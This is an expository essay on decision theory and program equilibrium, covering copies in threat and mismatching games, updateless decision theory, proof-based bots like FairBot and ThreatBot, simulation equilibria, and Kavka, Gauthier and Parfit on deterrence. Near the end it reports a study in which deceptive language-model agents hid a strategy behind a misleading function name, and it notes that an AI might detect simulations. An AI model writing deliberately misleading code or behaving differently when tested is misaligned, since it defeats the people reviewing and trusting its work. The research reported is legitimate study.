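One commenter replied that copies can easily mismatch if they can see who is player 1 and who is player 2, by adopting the policy "heads as player 1, tails as player 2". The author answered that numbered twins in a prisoner's dilemma needn't make the same choice either. The labels that let copies win the mismatching game also remove the guarantee that they will match in the dilemma.

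A signal has to look different to the two players to be useful as a label. A traffic light, the commenter's example, works because one driver sees red and the other green, whereas a coin that both can see gives exact copies the same input. Talking doesn't help exact copies either, because each could already work out the other's message by asking what she would say herself. Another commenter suggested a method from distributed computing, where many processors run the same program. Each copy tosses a coin *n* times and they exchange the results as binary numbers, with the lower number taking one role and the higher number the other. The coins must be independent, in which case copies who toss ten times each will tie on average once in 1,024 attempts.

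An exploitative threat works only if the players do different things, so copies need labels or separate randomness to attempt one. But being able to attempt a threat doesn't mean they should want to, because mismatching helps only one player in the nuclear game, whereas it helps both in the penny game.

*A puzzle for causal decision theory* (2008), by the philosopher Schwarz, describes a game in which two players each get 0 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they choose differently. Exact duplicates in a deterministic world should apparently choose option 2, but Schwarz could not see how to derive this from causal decision theory. If one of them had chosen option 1 instead, nothing would have changed in the other's brain, and both would have got 2. But a player who actually decides on option 1 can be certain that her duplicate has too. A commenter noted that tossing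 fair coins would be worth 1.25 on average if the coins were independent, but in this world they would land the same way. If the duplicates could see their player numbers, they could choose differently and get 2 each.

### Choosing a whole policy

The early version of updateless decision theory picked each act separately and could fail even when the copies had labels. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the most immediate consequence of an output is that every program running the agent's procedure on the same input receives that output. It is less clear what the procedure returns for a different input.

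In the mismatching game with numbered players, player 1 has to decide what her choosing heads would imply about player 2's choice. If she assumes player 2 will make the same choice, heads and tails both lose. If she assumes player 2 will make the opposite choice, heads and tails both win, so she is indifferent and might pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet. Player 2 can reason the same way and also pick heads, and then they lose.

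An agent using the revised version compares whole policies instead. The numbered game has four: always heads, always tails, heads as player 1 and tails as player 2, and the reverse. The last two win. Both copies make the same comparison and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same winning policy. Each then takes the action that policy assigns to her number.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. In the original, an agent with input *X* gives each output *Y* the value

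EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

Here *E* is a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values that history, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability of the history if the agent answers *X* with *Y*. The sum is over all possible histories. In the amended version, the agent gives each policy *f* the value

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

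The agent chooses the policy with the highest value and then does what that policy prescribes for the input *X*. The choice of policy doesn't depend on the input, so a leader and a follower who are copies make the same calculation.

This works well if the players want the same thing. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that if all the players value every outcome alike, it is an equilibrium for them all to use the updateless theory, and they get the highest expected payoff available. The post adds that this doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently. The same is true of the nuclear game. But two copies that are equally likely to be the leader value every shared policy alike, because they have the same chances of the same payoffs.

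### Before the roles are known

Suppose each copy expects to be the leader with probability *p*. If both threaten as leader and comply as follower, each has an expected payoff of 5*p*. Under a fair policy, the follower cooperates and the leader copies the follower's action, so each gets 3 in either role. The threatening policy gives 2.5 at even odds and is better than the fair policy only if *p* is above 0.6.

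With the threat, the leader gains 2 points and the follower loses 3. In general, if the leader gains *G* from exploitation and the follower loses *L*, exploitation is better in advance only if *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). A leader who randomises his promise instead of threatening to nuke gains at most 4/3 points and the follower loses 2, so the threshold is again 0.6.

Blackmail does slightly better in the Baron and Countess game, where the payment only moves 10 points from one player to the other. "Blackmail as Baron, pay as Countess" is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. At even odds this is zero, the same as leaving each other alone, so any added loss or risk makes blackmail the worse policy. For example, if the Countess refuses 1 per cent of the time and the Baron carries out his threat, each copy expects to lose a point. In the nuclear game, the same risk of defiance raises the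 threshold from 0.6 to about 0.81.

If the copies can settle on a policy covering both roles, they don't need the nuclear threat. The policy "defect as leader, cooperate as follower" is also worth 5*p*, with no risk of ruin. The leader needs a threat only if the follower will decide for herself once she knows her role.

The case for the fair policy depends on the copies being able to cooperate without a threat. If they would otherwise both defect and get 1 point each, the threatening policy is better whenever *p* is above 0.2, and at *p* = 0.5 it is better by 1.5 points.

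Two exact copies with accurate beliefs also cannot both expect to lead with a probability above 0.6. If exactly one of them will lead, their chances add up to 1, and if they have the same information, each should put her own chance at a half. If one copy has good evidence that her chance is 0.7, the other's chance is 0.3, and they are no longer in the same position. The first would prefer the threatening policy, which is worth 3.5 to her. The second would prefer the fair policy, which is worth 3 to her, because the threatening one is worth only 1.5.

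### After the roles are known

Now suppose each copy has learned her role and cares only about her own payoff. The leader can bind herself to a reaction rule, and the follower sees the rule before she acts.

A leader who reasons causally will make the threat. The follower will see the rule, so the leader's choice has an ordinary causal effect on her, and her best reply is to comply. If anything, being copies makes the threat safer, because the leader would comply in the follower's position and can predict that her copy will too.

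An evidential reasoner also has a reason to threaten, because she already knows that she is the leader and no longer counts the payoff she would have had as follower. She would refrain only if her making the threat were strong enough evidence of defiance to put the probability that the follower defies it above 2/105. Because the players are alike, her threat might suggest that both are stubborn in either role, in which case the follower will defy it, or that both choose the highest payoff available in each role, in which case the follower will comply.

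A functional reasoner asks what would follow if her procedure gave a different output for "leader". The follower is running the procedure on a different input, so the follower's output might stay the same. The theory has no settled way to decide whether it would, as Schwarz complains. Even if the two outputs were connected, the connection would prevent the threat only if threatening as leader went with defying as follower.

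An updateless reasoner doesn't need any such connection between the leader's choice and the follower's. She evaluates each policy from before the roles were assigned, so the 0 she would have got as follower still counts. Her choice for the input "leader" determines both what she does now and what her copy would have done if their roles had been reversed. This connection is between two runs on the same input, so it is much easier to defend. If the two roles were equally likely, she therefore chooses the fair policy. But one of those runs is in a game that isn't taking place, and she gives up 2 points now because of it.

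The theories also give different answers depending on when the agent chooses. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a puzzle in which a predictor copies an agent and then tosses a coin. A causal reasoner who can commit before the copying accepts the deal the puzzle offers, because her commitment will affect the copy too. If she chooses after the copying, she refuses, even if she hasn't seen how the coin landed. A typical evidential reasoner accepts if she chooses before seeing how the coin landed and refuses if she chooses afterwards.

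The same reasoning applies to the nuclear game. The table assumes even odds, a follower who gives in to threats, and an agent who, before being copied, weights her two successors equally.

| Theory | Chooses before the copying | Chooses after the copying but before the roles | Chooses after learning that she leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Fair | Threaten | Threaten |
| Evidential | Fair | Fair | Threaten, unless this is evidence of defiance |
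| Functional | Fair | Fair | Depends on what a different output would change |
| Updateless | Fair | Fair | Fair |

In the middle column, the causal reasoner treats the other copy's policy as fixed. Committing to threaten gains her 2 points if she turns out to be the leader and doesn't change her payoff if she is the follower. Her copy makes the same commitment, so each has an expected payoff of 2.5 instead of 3.

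Some people would put functional decision theory in the last column, alongside the updateless theory. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, calls functional decision theory a variant of his updateless theory. A functional reasoner would choose the fair policy if she evaluated whole policies from the standpoint she had before learning her role.

### Whether this is concern for the other copy

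A sceptic could say that the updateless leader isn't really selfish. She gives up 2 points and the follower gains 3, a trade that a leader who cared equally about both of them would also make. Calculating from before the roles were known may just be a way of making her count the follower's payoff.

Dai's account of the theory gives some support to this objection. He calls values "indexical" if they depend on which person one is, as when someone cares more about herself because she is herself. The utility function in the updateless theory applies to the world as a whole, so it cannot represent such values. Dai thinks humans seem to have them and lists what to do about this as an open problem.

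His earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, describes three ways to design a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions. It could have a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of itself. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

An agent of the last kind would stop caring about her copy once she learned that she was the leader. Before the announcement she would want both copies to be fair, but afterwards she would want to threaten. If she foresaw this, she would want to change herself in advance. Dai says that agents who value their own perceptions are also unstable in this way. One example in the comments is an egoist who is about to be copied and knows that one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying,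 the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but if the copy is still an egoist, it will take the 1 unit for itself.

The fixed description avoids this instability, but it also removes any reason for one copy to blackmail the other. Two copies would have the same description, and therefore the same values. If the description fitted only one of them, both would want that one to do well, and the other would give way without a threat. If it fitted both equally, each would care about both. Dai adds that this design can't explain human selfishness, because people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

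A defender of the updateless leader can reply that the calculation used only self-interest. Before she knew her role, she could prefer an expected 3 to an expected 2.5 without caring about the other copy. Self-interest does differ from impartiality, and the two agree at even odds only because each role then has the same weight. If her chance of leading had been 0.7, self-interest would have favoured the threatening policy, which would have been worth 3.5 to her. An impartial agent would still have chosen the fair policy, because it gives the two copies 6 points in total and the threat gives them 5.

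In a similar discussion under Dai's 2023 post, one commenter suggested that agents who cooperate with their own kind might be thought of as caring about a larger group. Someone replied that such an agent would exploit another of its kind if it could do so without harming its own interests, for example in a one-off game where it alone decides whether to attack. The first commenter answered with a story about an agent that has just woken up and whose utility function is in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, the agent can commit to cooperating with every other agent that faces the same choice. The commenter expected this commitment to make each agent better off on average and to stop an agent from later killing a sleeping one to steal five dollars.

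### Which starting point

The envelope story relies on self-interest, but it starts long before roles are assigned. An agent that doesn't know its own goals might have anyone's, so self-interest gives it reason to care about nearly everybody's. Dai similarly points out that an agent whose values have narrowed with each observation is no longer selfish if it returns to the values it had before the first one. How impartial the updateless leader seems therefore depends on how far back her prior goes.

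The fair policy is easiest to defend if there really was an earlier moment of choice. An egoist about to be copied can have a selfish interest in both of her successors. Another commenter on Dai's 2023 post thought that an agent who doesn't commit to caring about its copies is irrational, much like a person whose earlier and later selves disagree. But if somebody built two identical programs, one as a leader and one as a follower, and told each its role as soon as it started, neither was ever uncertain of its role. A leader who reasons from even odds is then using a probability it never held. It could equally start from a prior in which it was certain to lead, and blackmail would then be worth 5.

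Even an agent that is uncertain about its role may not know which probability to use. *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes two popular rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists. One treats the reasoner as a random member of the observers who actually exist, and the other also gives more weight to possibilities with more observers. The rules can give different probabilities if chance determines the number of copies, and neither is enough to turn probabilities into decisions. With exactly two copies and one leader, both rules give each copy a probability of one half of being the leader.

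Equal chances and equal stakes make the calculation unusually easy. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory, says the only games its author had any idea how to solve this way were very symmetric. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post expected symmetry-based cooperation to be fragile if the players' code or situations differed a little, and noted that players who know each other's source code don't need the symmetry.

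## Programs that read each other's code

Players who know each other's source code can cooperate without being alike, but they can also make very convincing threats. If a program acts for its owner and she can't change it after submitting it, she can't back out of a threat. A copy is also easy to define exactly in this setting, as a player who submits the same program.

### Program games

Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 studied games between programs that read each other's code. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced the term in its title, which game theorists now use.

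Any ordinary game can be turned into a program game, in which each owner submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and outputs an action, which it may choose at random. The owners then get the original game's payoffs for those actions. The rules have to exclude programs that run forever. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither owner can gain by changing only their own program.

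A program can refer to its own text by a standard programming trick. McAfee and Howard both used this to write a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both owners submit CliqueBot in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each owner gets 3. An owner who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

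Changing one program changes what the other does, so a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, as she could when the players received a measurement of their similarity. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts work similarly, because each party's commitment depends on the other's.

Tennenholtz also proved that a pair of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if some pair of strategies, with any randomization done independently, produces it and each player gets at least her minmax value. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to when she responds as well as possible. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

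To support a suitable pair of payoffs, each program checks whether the other is the one it expects. If so, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. If not, it plays a strategy that holds the other owner to her minmax value, so she can't gain by submitting a different program. Payoffs below the minmax value can't be supported because, in a two-player game, an owner can guarantee that value with a program that ignores the other's code and plays her safest strategy.

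### What Nuke makes possible

In the ordinary dilemma, each owner's minmax value is 1, which she can secure by submitting "always defect", so no program equilibrium gives one owner 5 and the other 0. An owner can get at most 13/3 in equilibrium. Her program then cooperates one time in three, the other owner's program always cooperates with it, and the other owner gets exactly 1. The leader who randomised his reward faced the same limit.

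Nuke lowers the minmax value from 1 to −100. The outcome with payoffs of 5 and 0 now satisfies Tennenholtz's conditions, and these two programs support it:

```
Threatener(other's code):
    if the other program is Victim: Defect
    otherwise: Nuke

Victim(other's code):
    if the other program is Threatener: Cooperate
    otherwise: Defect
```

If Victim's owner submits any other program, Threatener nukes it and she gets −100 instead of 0. If Threatener's owner submits any other program, Victim defects and she gets at most 1 instead of 5.

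The earlier objections to nuclear threats are weak here. The threat no longer fails the test of subgame perfection, because nobody makes a choice after submitting a program. The objection that Defect weakly dominates Nuke doesn't apply either, because against Victim, Threatener's owner would lose at least 4 points by submitting "always defect" instead. If there is a chance *e* that the other owner submits something other than Victim, Threatener has an expected score of at least 5 − 105*e* and any alternative has at most 1 + 4*e*, so Threatener is better as long as *e* is below 4/109, or about 3.7 per cent.

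The threat benefits Threatener's owner only if Victim cooperates because of it, so it matters that Victim checks whom it is playing. If Victim always cooperated, the pair would still be an equilibrium, but Threatener's owner could get the same 5 by submitting "always defect", which never does worse than Threatener.

Swapping the two programs gives another equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which owner submits which. If both owners submit Threatener, each program finds that the other isn't Victim, and both nuke.

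### Submitting the same program

A nuclear version of CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy and nukes every other program. Two copies get 3 each, and an owner who submits a different program against it gets −100. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but the original CliqueBot's threat to defect was already enough to do that.

The nuclear version does much worse than the ordinary one when two programs differ by accident. CliqueBot compares texts, so it treats two versions with slightly different wording as different programs even if they do exactly the same thing. Suppose two owners both intend to submit the same clique program, but their texts differ with probability *m*. Each owner's expected payoff is 3 − 2*m* with the ordinary version and 3 − 103*m* with the nuclear one. If *m* is 1 per cent, these are 2.98 and 1.97. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of clique programs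 to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques", and that description would be almost literally true of the nuclear version.

Two copies of a program can't exploit each other if the program is deterministic and neither copy receives a role label. Each copy runs the same code on the same input, so both output the same action. Independent coin tosses could make the copies act differently, but their expected payoffs would still be equal. Since no outcome gives the two copies more than 6 points in total, neither could expect more than 3.

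The rules allow the owners to submit different programs, though, and they do so in the equilibrium with Threatener and Victim. If the owners are exact copies with the same inputs, they will submit the same program, and 3 is the most either can expect. The program game makes threats credible, but the argument against threatening a copy still depends on how the owners choose their programs.

### Proof instead of comparison

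Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could cooperate with others that don't share its text. If it simulated its opponent and copied the result, it would run forever against another program that did the same. They instead used FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. As long as these axioms don't prove anything false, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

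Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious from their rule, which both would follow by cooperating if each can prove that the other cooperates, or by defecting if neither can. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.

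Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. The argument then goes as follows:

1. From the programs' code, arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of *B*, then *A*" and "if there is a proof of *A*, then *B*".
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each part.
3. Arithmetic can therefore prove "if there is a proof of '*A* and *B*', then *A* and *B*".
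4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "*A* and *B*". Both programs find proofs that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Two copycats also had several consistent outcomes, and their rules didn't determine which would occur. Two FairBots cooperate because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates and defects only if it finds none. If the rule were "defect if I can prove that the other defects, otherwise cooperate", two copies would both defect, by the same argument, even though this rule sounds more generous.

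A practical version of FairBot can search only for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. The two programs can also use different programming languages, and even different sets of axioms within certain limits.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues call CooperateBot. They consider this a waste, like doing a cold virus a favour because it hasn't made you sicker. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, but defects against CooperateBot.

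For the second proof, PrudentBot needs a stronger system, Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Barasz and colleagues also proved that a program that uses only proofs about behaviour needs some test involving a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot.

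### A threat that uses proof

The nuclear threat also has a proof-based version. ThreatBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and nukes otherwise. It gets a payoff of 5 against CooperateBot, because it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate.

FairBot doesn't give in to ThreatBot. ThreatBot's code contains no instruction to cooperate, so FairBot can't prove that ThreatBot will cooperate, and it defects. ThreatBot then can't prove that FairBot cooperates, so it nukes. Two copies of ThreatBot also nuke each other, because neither ever cooperates and so neither can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem doesn't help them, because neither has a rule of the form "if I can prove that you cooperate, I will too".

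Suppose a deterrent program, DeterBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and nukes otherwise. The argument that two FairBots cooperate depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so two DeterBots also cooperate, as do a DeterBot and a FairBot.

ThreatBot can profit from a threat only if its opponent responds to threats. YieldBot is such an opponent. It cooperates if it can prove, in the stronger system, that its opponent nukes DefectBot, and defects otherwise. ThreatBot passes this test, so YieldBot cooperates. ThreatBot can prove that YieldBot will cooperate, so it defects. The table gives each program's payoff against five opponents.

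| Opponent | ThreatBot | DeterBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| DefectBot | −100 | −100 | 1 |
| FairBot | −100 | 3 | 3 |
| YieldBot | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Its own copy | −100 | 3 | 3 |

ThreatBot does better than PrudentBot only against YieldBot. PrudentBot can exploit CooperateBot without threatening anyone, and it doesn't ruin itself when it meets a defector, a FairBot or a copy.

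ThreatBot and YieldBot are also a program equilibrium. ThreatBot's owner gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. YieldBot's owner can't get more than 0, because ThreatBot nukes any program that it can't prove will cooperate. This equilibrium doesn't depend on the exact wording of either program, so proof makes both cooperation and exploitation more robust. An owner therefore can't rely on the fragility of clique programs to protect her from threats.

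Barasz and colleagues left open how their programs should work in games more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma. They noted that natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without solving them. They also called their setting artificial, because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require extremely long computations.

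### Simulation

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but one can still run it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that runs its opponent without an endless regress. With a small probability *ε*, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, one may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each step has a probability *ε* of ending the chain, so the chain almost certainly ends. The last program cooperates and the others copy that move, so they all cooperate.

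Oesterheld's program resembles tit for tat, the strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real decision to the last. With the payoffs used here, two such programs are an equilibrium if *ε* is at most 1/3. An owner whose program defects with a small probability *d* gains about 2*d* directly and loses about 3(1 − *ε*)*d* because the other program copies some of the defections.

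A program can also use simulation to make a threat. Suppose a program defects outright with probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates its opponent, then defects if the simulated opponent cooperates and nukes if it doesn't. Against a program that always cooperates, the threatener gets 5 and the victim gets 0. The victim's owner can't gain by submitting another program as long as the threatener simulates at least one time in a hundred. Against its own copy, the threatener nukes whenever it runs a simulation, because the simulated copy never cooperates. If *ε* is 0.01, only one game in 10,000 between the two copies ends without a nuke.

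Oesterheld's method looks back only one round, and with three or more players the number of simulations can grow without end if each program simulates two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving each program a sequence of random numbers. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *ε* and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds. It then simulates every program in each of those rounds, passing on a shortened sequence so that the simulated programs count fewer earlier rounds. A simulated program can't tell that it is in a simulation, much as a player in a repeated game may not know which round will be the last.

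If all the programs can see the same random numbers, Cooper and colleagues' method supports any feasible payoffs above the players' minmax values. Without shared random numbers, it supports fewer. Suppose a program deviates from the agreed outcome with probability *q*. The other programs see a deviation in simulation with probability at most *q*, and a simulated deviation may not coincide with a real one. The program therefore sometimes goes unpunished for a real deviation and is sometimes punished for one that happened only in simulation. Cooper and colleagues showed that an outcome can be an equilibrium only if deviating is unprofitable for every choice of *q*, and that a slightly stronger condition guarantees that the outcome is an equilibrium.

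In the nuclear game, the gamble is a bad one. Let the ruinous payoff be −*L*. If the victim defects with probability *q*, and the threatener nukes with the same probability but independently, the victim's expected payoff is

*q*(1 − *q*) − *Lq*.

If *L* is 100, this is negative for any positive *q*, so the exploitative outcome is still an equilibrium. If *L* were 1/2, a victim who defected rarely enough would gain, and the outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's programs would still support the outcome, because they punish a change in the code every time, and even a payoff of −1/2 is worse than 0.

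Cooper and colleagues also proved that, without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which equilibria they can achieve in that case is an open question.

### When only one player can simulate

An AI company might share its code with a customer who keeps her own plans private. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games like this, in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. The other player can't tell whether the first has done so.

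In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes the savings and the gains, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, Alice expects dishonesty and walks away. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats only 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates the system with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues proved that cheap simulation generally makes such an improvement possible when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation.

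Simulation can also make both players worse off. In another of their examples, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them would protect his share with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate him, she can learn the password and steal the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither of them earns the 100.

In games of threats, a player who simulates her opponent may give him the advantage. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes her best reply to what she learns, so she never carries out a threat that would lower her own payoff. Suppose she always simulates in the game where each player either threatens or yields. If she learns that the other player will threaten, she yields, since 0 is better than −100. He knows this, so he threatens and gets 5. She gets 0, compared with 2.94 in the mixed equilibrium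 without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues found the same pattern in games such as Chicken, where rewarding a player for simulating removes the equilibrium that favours her.

In the nuclear game, a simulator who always makes her best reply is like the responder in the game with turns, so both players defect and get 1. If she could also bind herself to a reaction rule, she would get 5, like the Baron. Her gain from simulation therefore depends on whether she can commit. Kovařík and colleagues think it is worth extending their model to simulators who make such threats.

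They also point out that the simulated player might hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it. A sophisticated AI system might be able to tell a simulation from the real game. Any of these would undermine a threat as well as a promise.

### Language models as authors of programs

Researchers have begun to test program games on AI systems. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Two agents each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other. During play, each program could read the other's current code. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs.

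All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, but had different instructions. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so cooperatively, and some were allowed to deceive their opponents, including in how they wrote their code. They were therefore near copies with different inputs, much like the leader and follower in the previous section.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't outscore them by much. Both the deceptive agents and the score maximisers took only a moderate number of points from the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would evolve if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

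The programs relied on reading each other's code mainly in the first of the ten matches. After that, the agents mostly wrote simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves, like tit for tat. This makes sense in a repeated game, where a player can punish defection in the next round, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about commitments in a single round. The agents also had no move like Nuke, so the worst they could threaten was to defect.

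A program making a nuclear threat would have to read its opponent's code very accurately. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. After the researchers had removed comments and replaced informative class names, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. If a threatener mistook compliance for defiance 12 per cent of the time, the exploitative threat would have an expected payoff of −7.6, compared with 1 from mutual defection. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the error rate would have to fall below the earlier limit of about 3.8 per cent.

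Code can also be deliberately misleading. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It told the programmer to hide this in a function called `naive_greedy_move`, so that it would look like a much simpler rule. A misleading function name might similarly fool a reader about a threat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification, so their agents had no guarantee like the one FairBot gets from a proof.

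## Keeping to a policy after the threat has been made

A player can't reconsider a nuclear threat made by a program she has already submitted. A player who can still change her mind has to decide what to do if the threat fails, and she would lose 101 points by nuking a defector. The victim of a binding threat faces a similar choice, since she would lose 100 points by refusing. If the players will never meet again, neither punishing nor refusing can bring any later benefit, and neither is subgame perfect. But a player known for punishing or refusing might have benefited from that reputation.

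### From a good policy to a rational act

The case for calling the costly act rational goes roughly like this:

1. Before the game, the policy has a higher expected payoff than any other.
2. The player can adopt the policy only by really intending to do the costly act if the occasion arises, because the other player would see through a bluff.
3. If it is rational to adopt a policy, it is rational to do what the policy requires when the occasion arises.
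4. The costly act is therefore rational.

One can calculate whether the policy has the highest expected payoff, and the answer depends on how often the other player would defy it. Whether a bluff would be enough depends on how well the other player can read her. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third premise, which links the policy to the act. A policy of punishing gets its high payoff from the cases where the threat works, but the punishment happens only when the threat has failed.

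The argument supports a victim's refusal to give in as much as a threatener's punishment. If each adopts her policy without knowing about the other's, both get −100, and both can use the argument to defend what they did.

### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that a rational and good person could even form the intention to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he considered an agent who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and the retaliation would do little or no more harm than the attack. But if the attack came anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

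In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka gives the example of a nation deciding what to do after a surprise nuclear attack has destroyed it. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. It would also kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout and dust to the atmosphere to end the human race.

Kavka drew three paradoxes from such cases. First, it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong, although people usually think that intending a wrong is itself wrong. Second, a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Third, she would therefore have to corrupt herself on purpose to do the right thing and prevent the attack.

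The second paradox is a problem for the second premise, because the agent who most needs the intention may be unable to form it. Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 raises the same problem without the moral stakes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this now, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it. A player in the nuclear game is in much the same position if she knows that, once her threat had failed, she would rather defect than nuke.

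In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis praised Kavka for separating these cases from ordinary deterrence. If a deterrent intention is too risky or too unlikely to succeed, it is wrong to form it, and no paradox arises.

### Gauthier and Parfit

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier accepted the whole argument. He thought that an agent should count the loss from carrying out a threat only once, when deciding whether to adopt the policy, and should weight it by the chance that the threat will fail. If the policy is still worth adopting, the agent shouldn't count the loss again after the threat fails, so a rational deterrer carries out the threat.

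Gauthier retreated from this in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He now asked whether an agent who keeps to her plan still does better than if she had never adopted it. A player who has promised to cooperate in return for cooperation passes this test. She could get 5 by breaking her word, but she gets 3 by keeping it and would have expected only 1 without the promise. A player who nukes after a failed threat fails the test, because she gets −100 and could have had 1 by never threatening. Gauthier concluded that it isn't rational to carry out such a threat, or to make it sincerely.

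The revised test divides the deterrent policy into a promise, which is worth keeping, and a threat, which is not. It also counts against the victim's refusing once a binding threat has arrived, because refusing then gives her −100, whereas without a policy of refusal she would have complied and got 0.

Derek Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it follows from a policy that was rational to adopt. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people on a desert island who are transparent, meaning that each can see what the other is disposed to do. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. By threatening to destroy the island with a bomb, he makes the other work as his slave. The slave escapes by making himself a threat-ignorer. Since the threat-fulfiller can see this and doesn't want to die, he has no reason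 to go on threatening.

Then, by bad luck, the threat-fulfiller briefly forgets that the other has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer ignores him, and they die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but that refusing to hand over the coconut was still irrational. He calls this rational irrationality. A disposition can be the best one to have even if some of the acts it leads to are disastrous and pointless.

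Gauthier's first view has the advantage that a rational agent never has to regard her own best policy as a source of mistakes. But the coconut example is a hard case for it, because the threat-ignorer knows that refusing will kill him and benefit nobody. The only argument for refusing is that he was right to become someone who would refuse.

Other philosophers have tried to defend keeping to a plan without comparing acts and policies directly. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider. An agent who doesn't reconsider never compares a coconut with her life. This plausibly explains why someone should stick to a diet, but the more an agent stands to lose, the harder it is to explain why she shouldn't reconsider.

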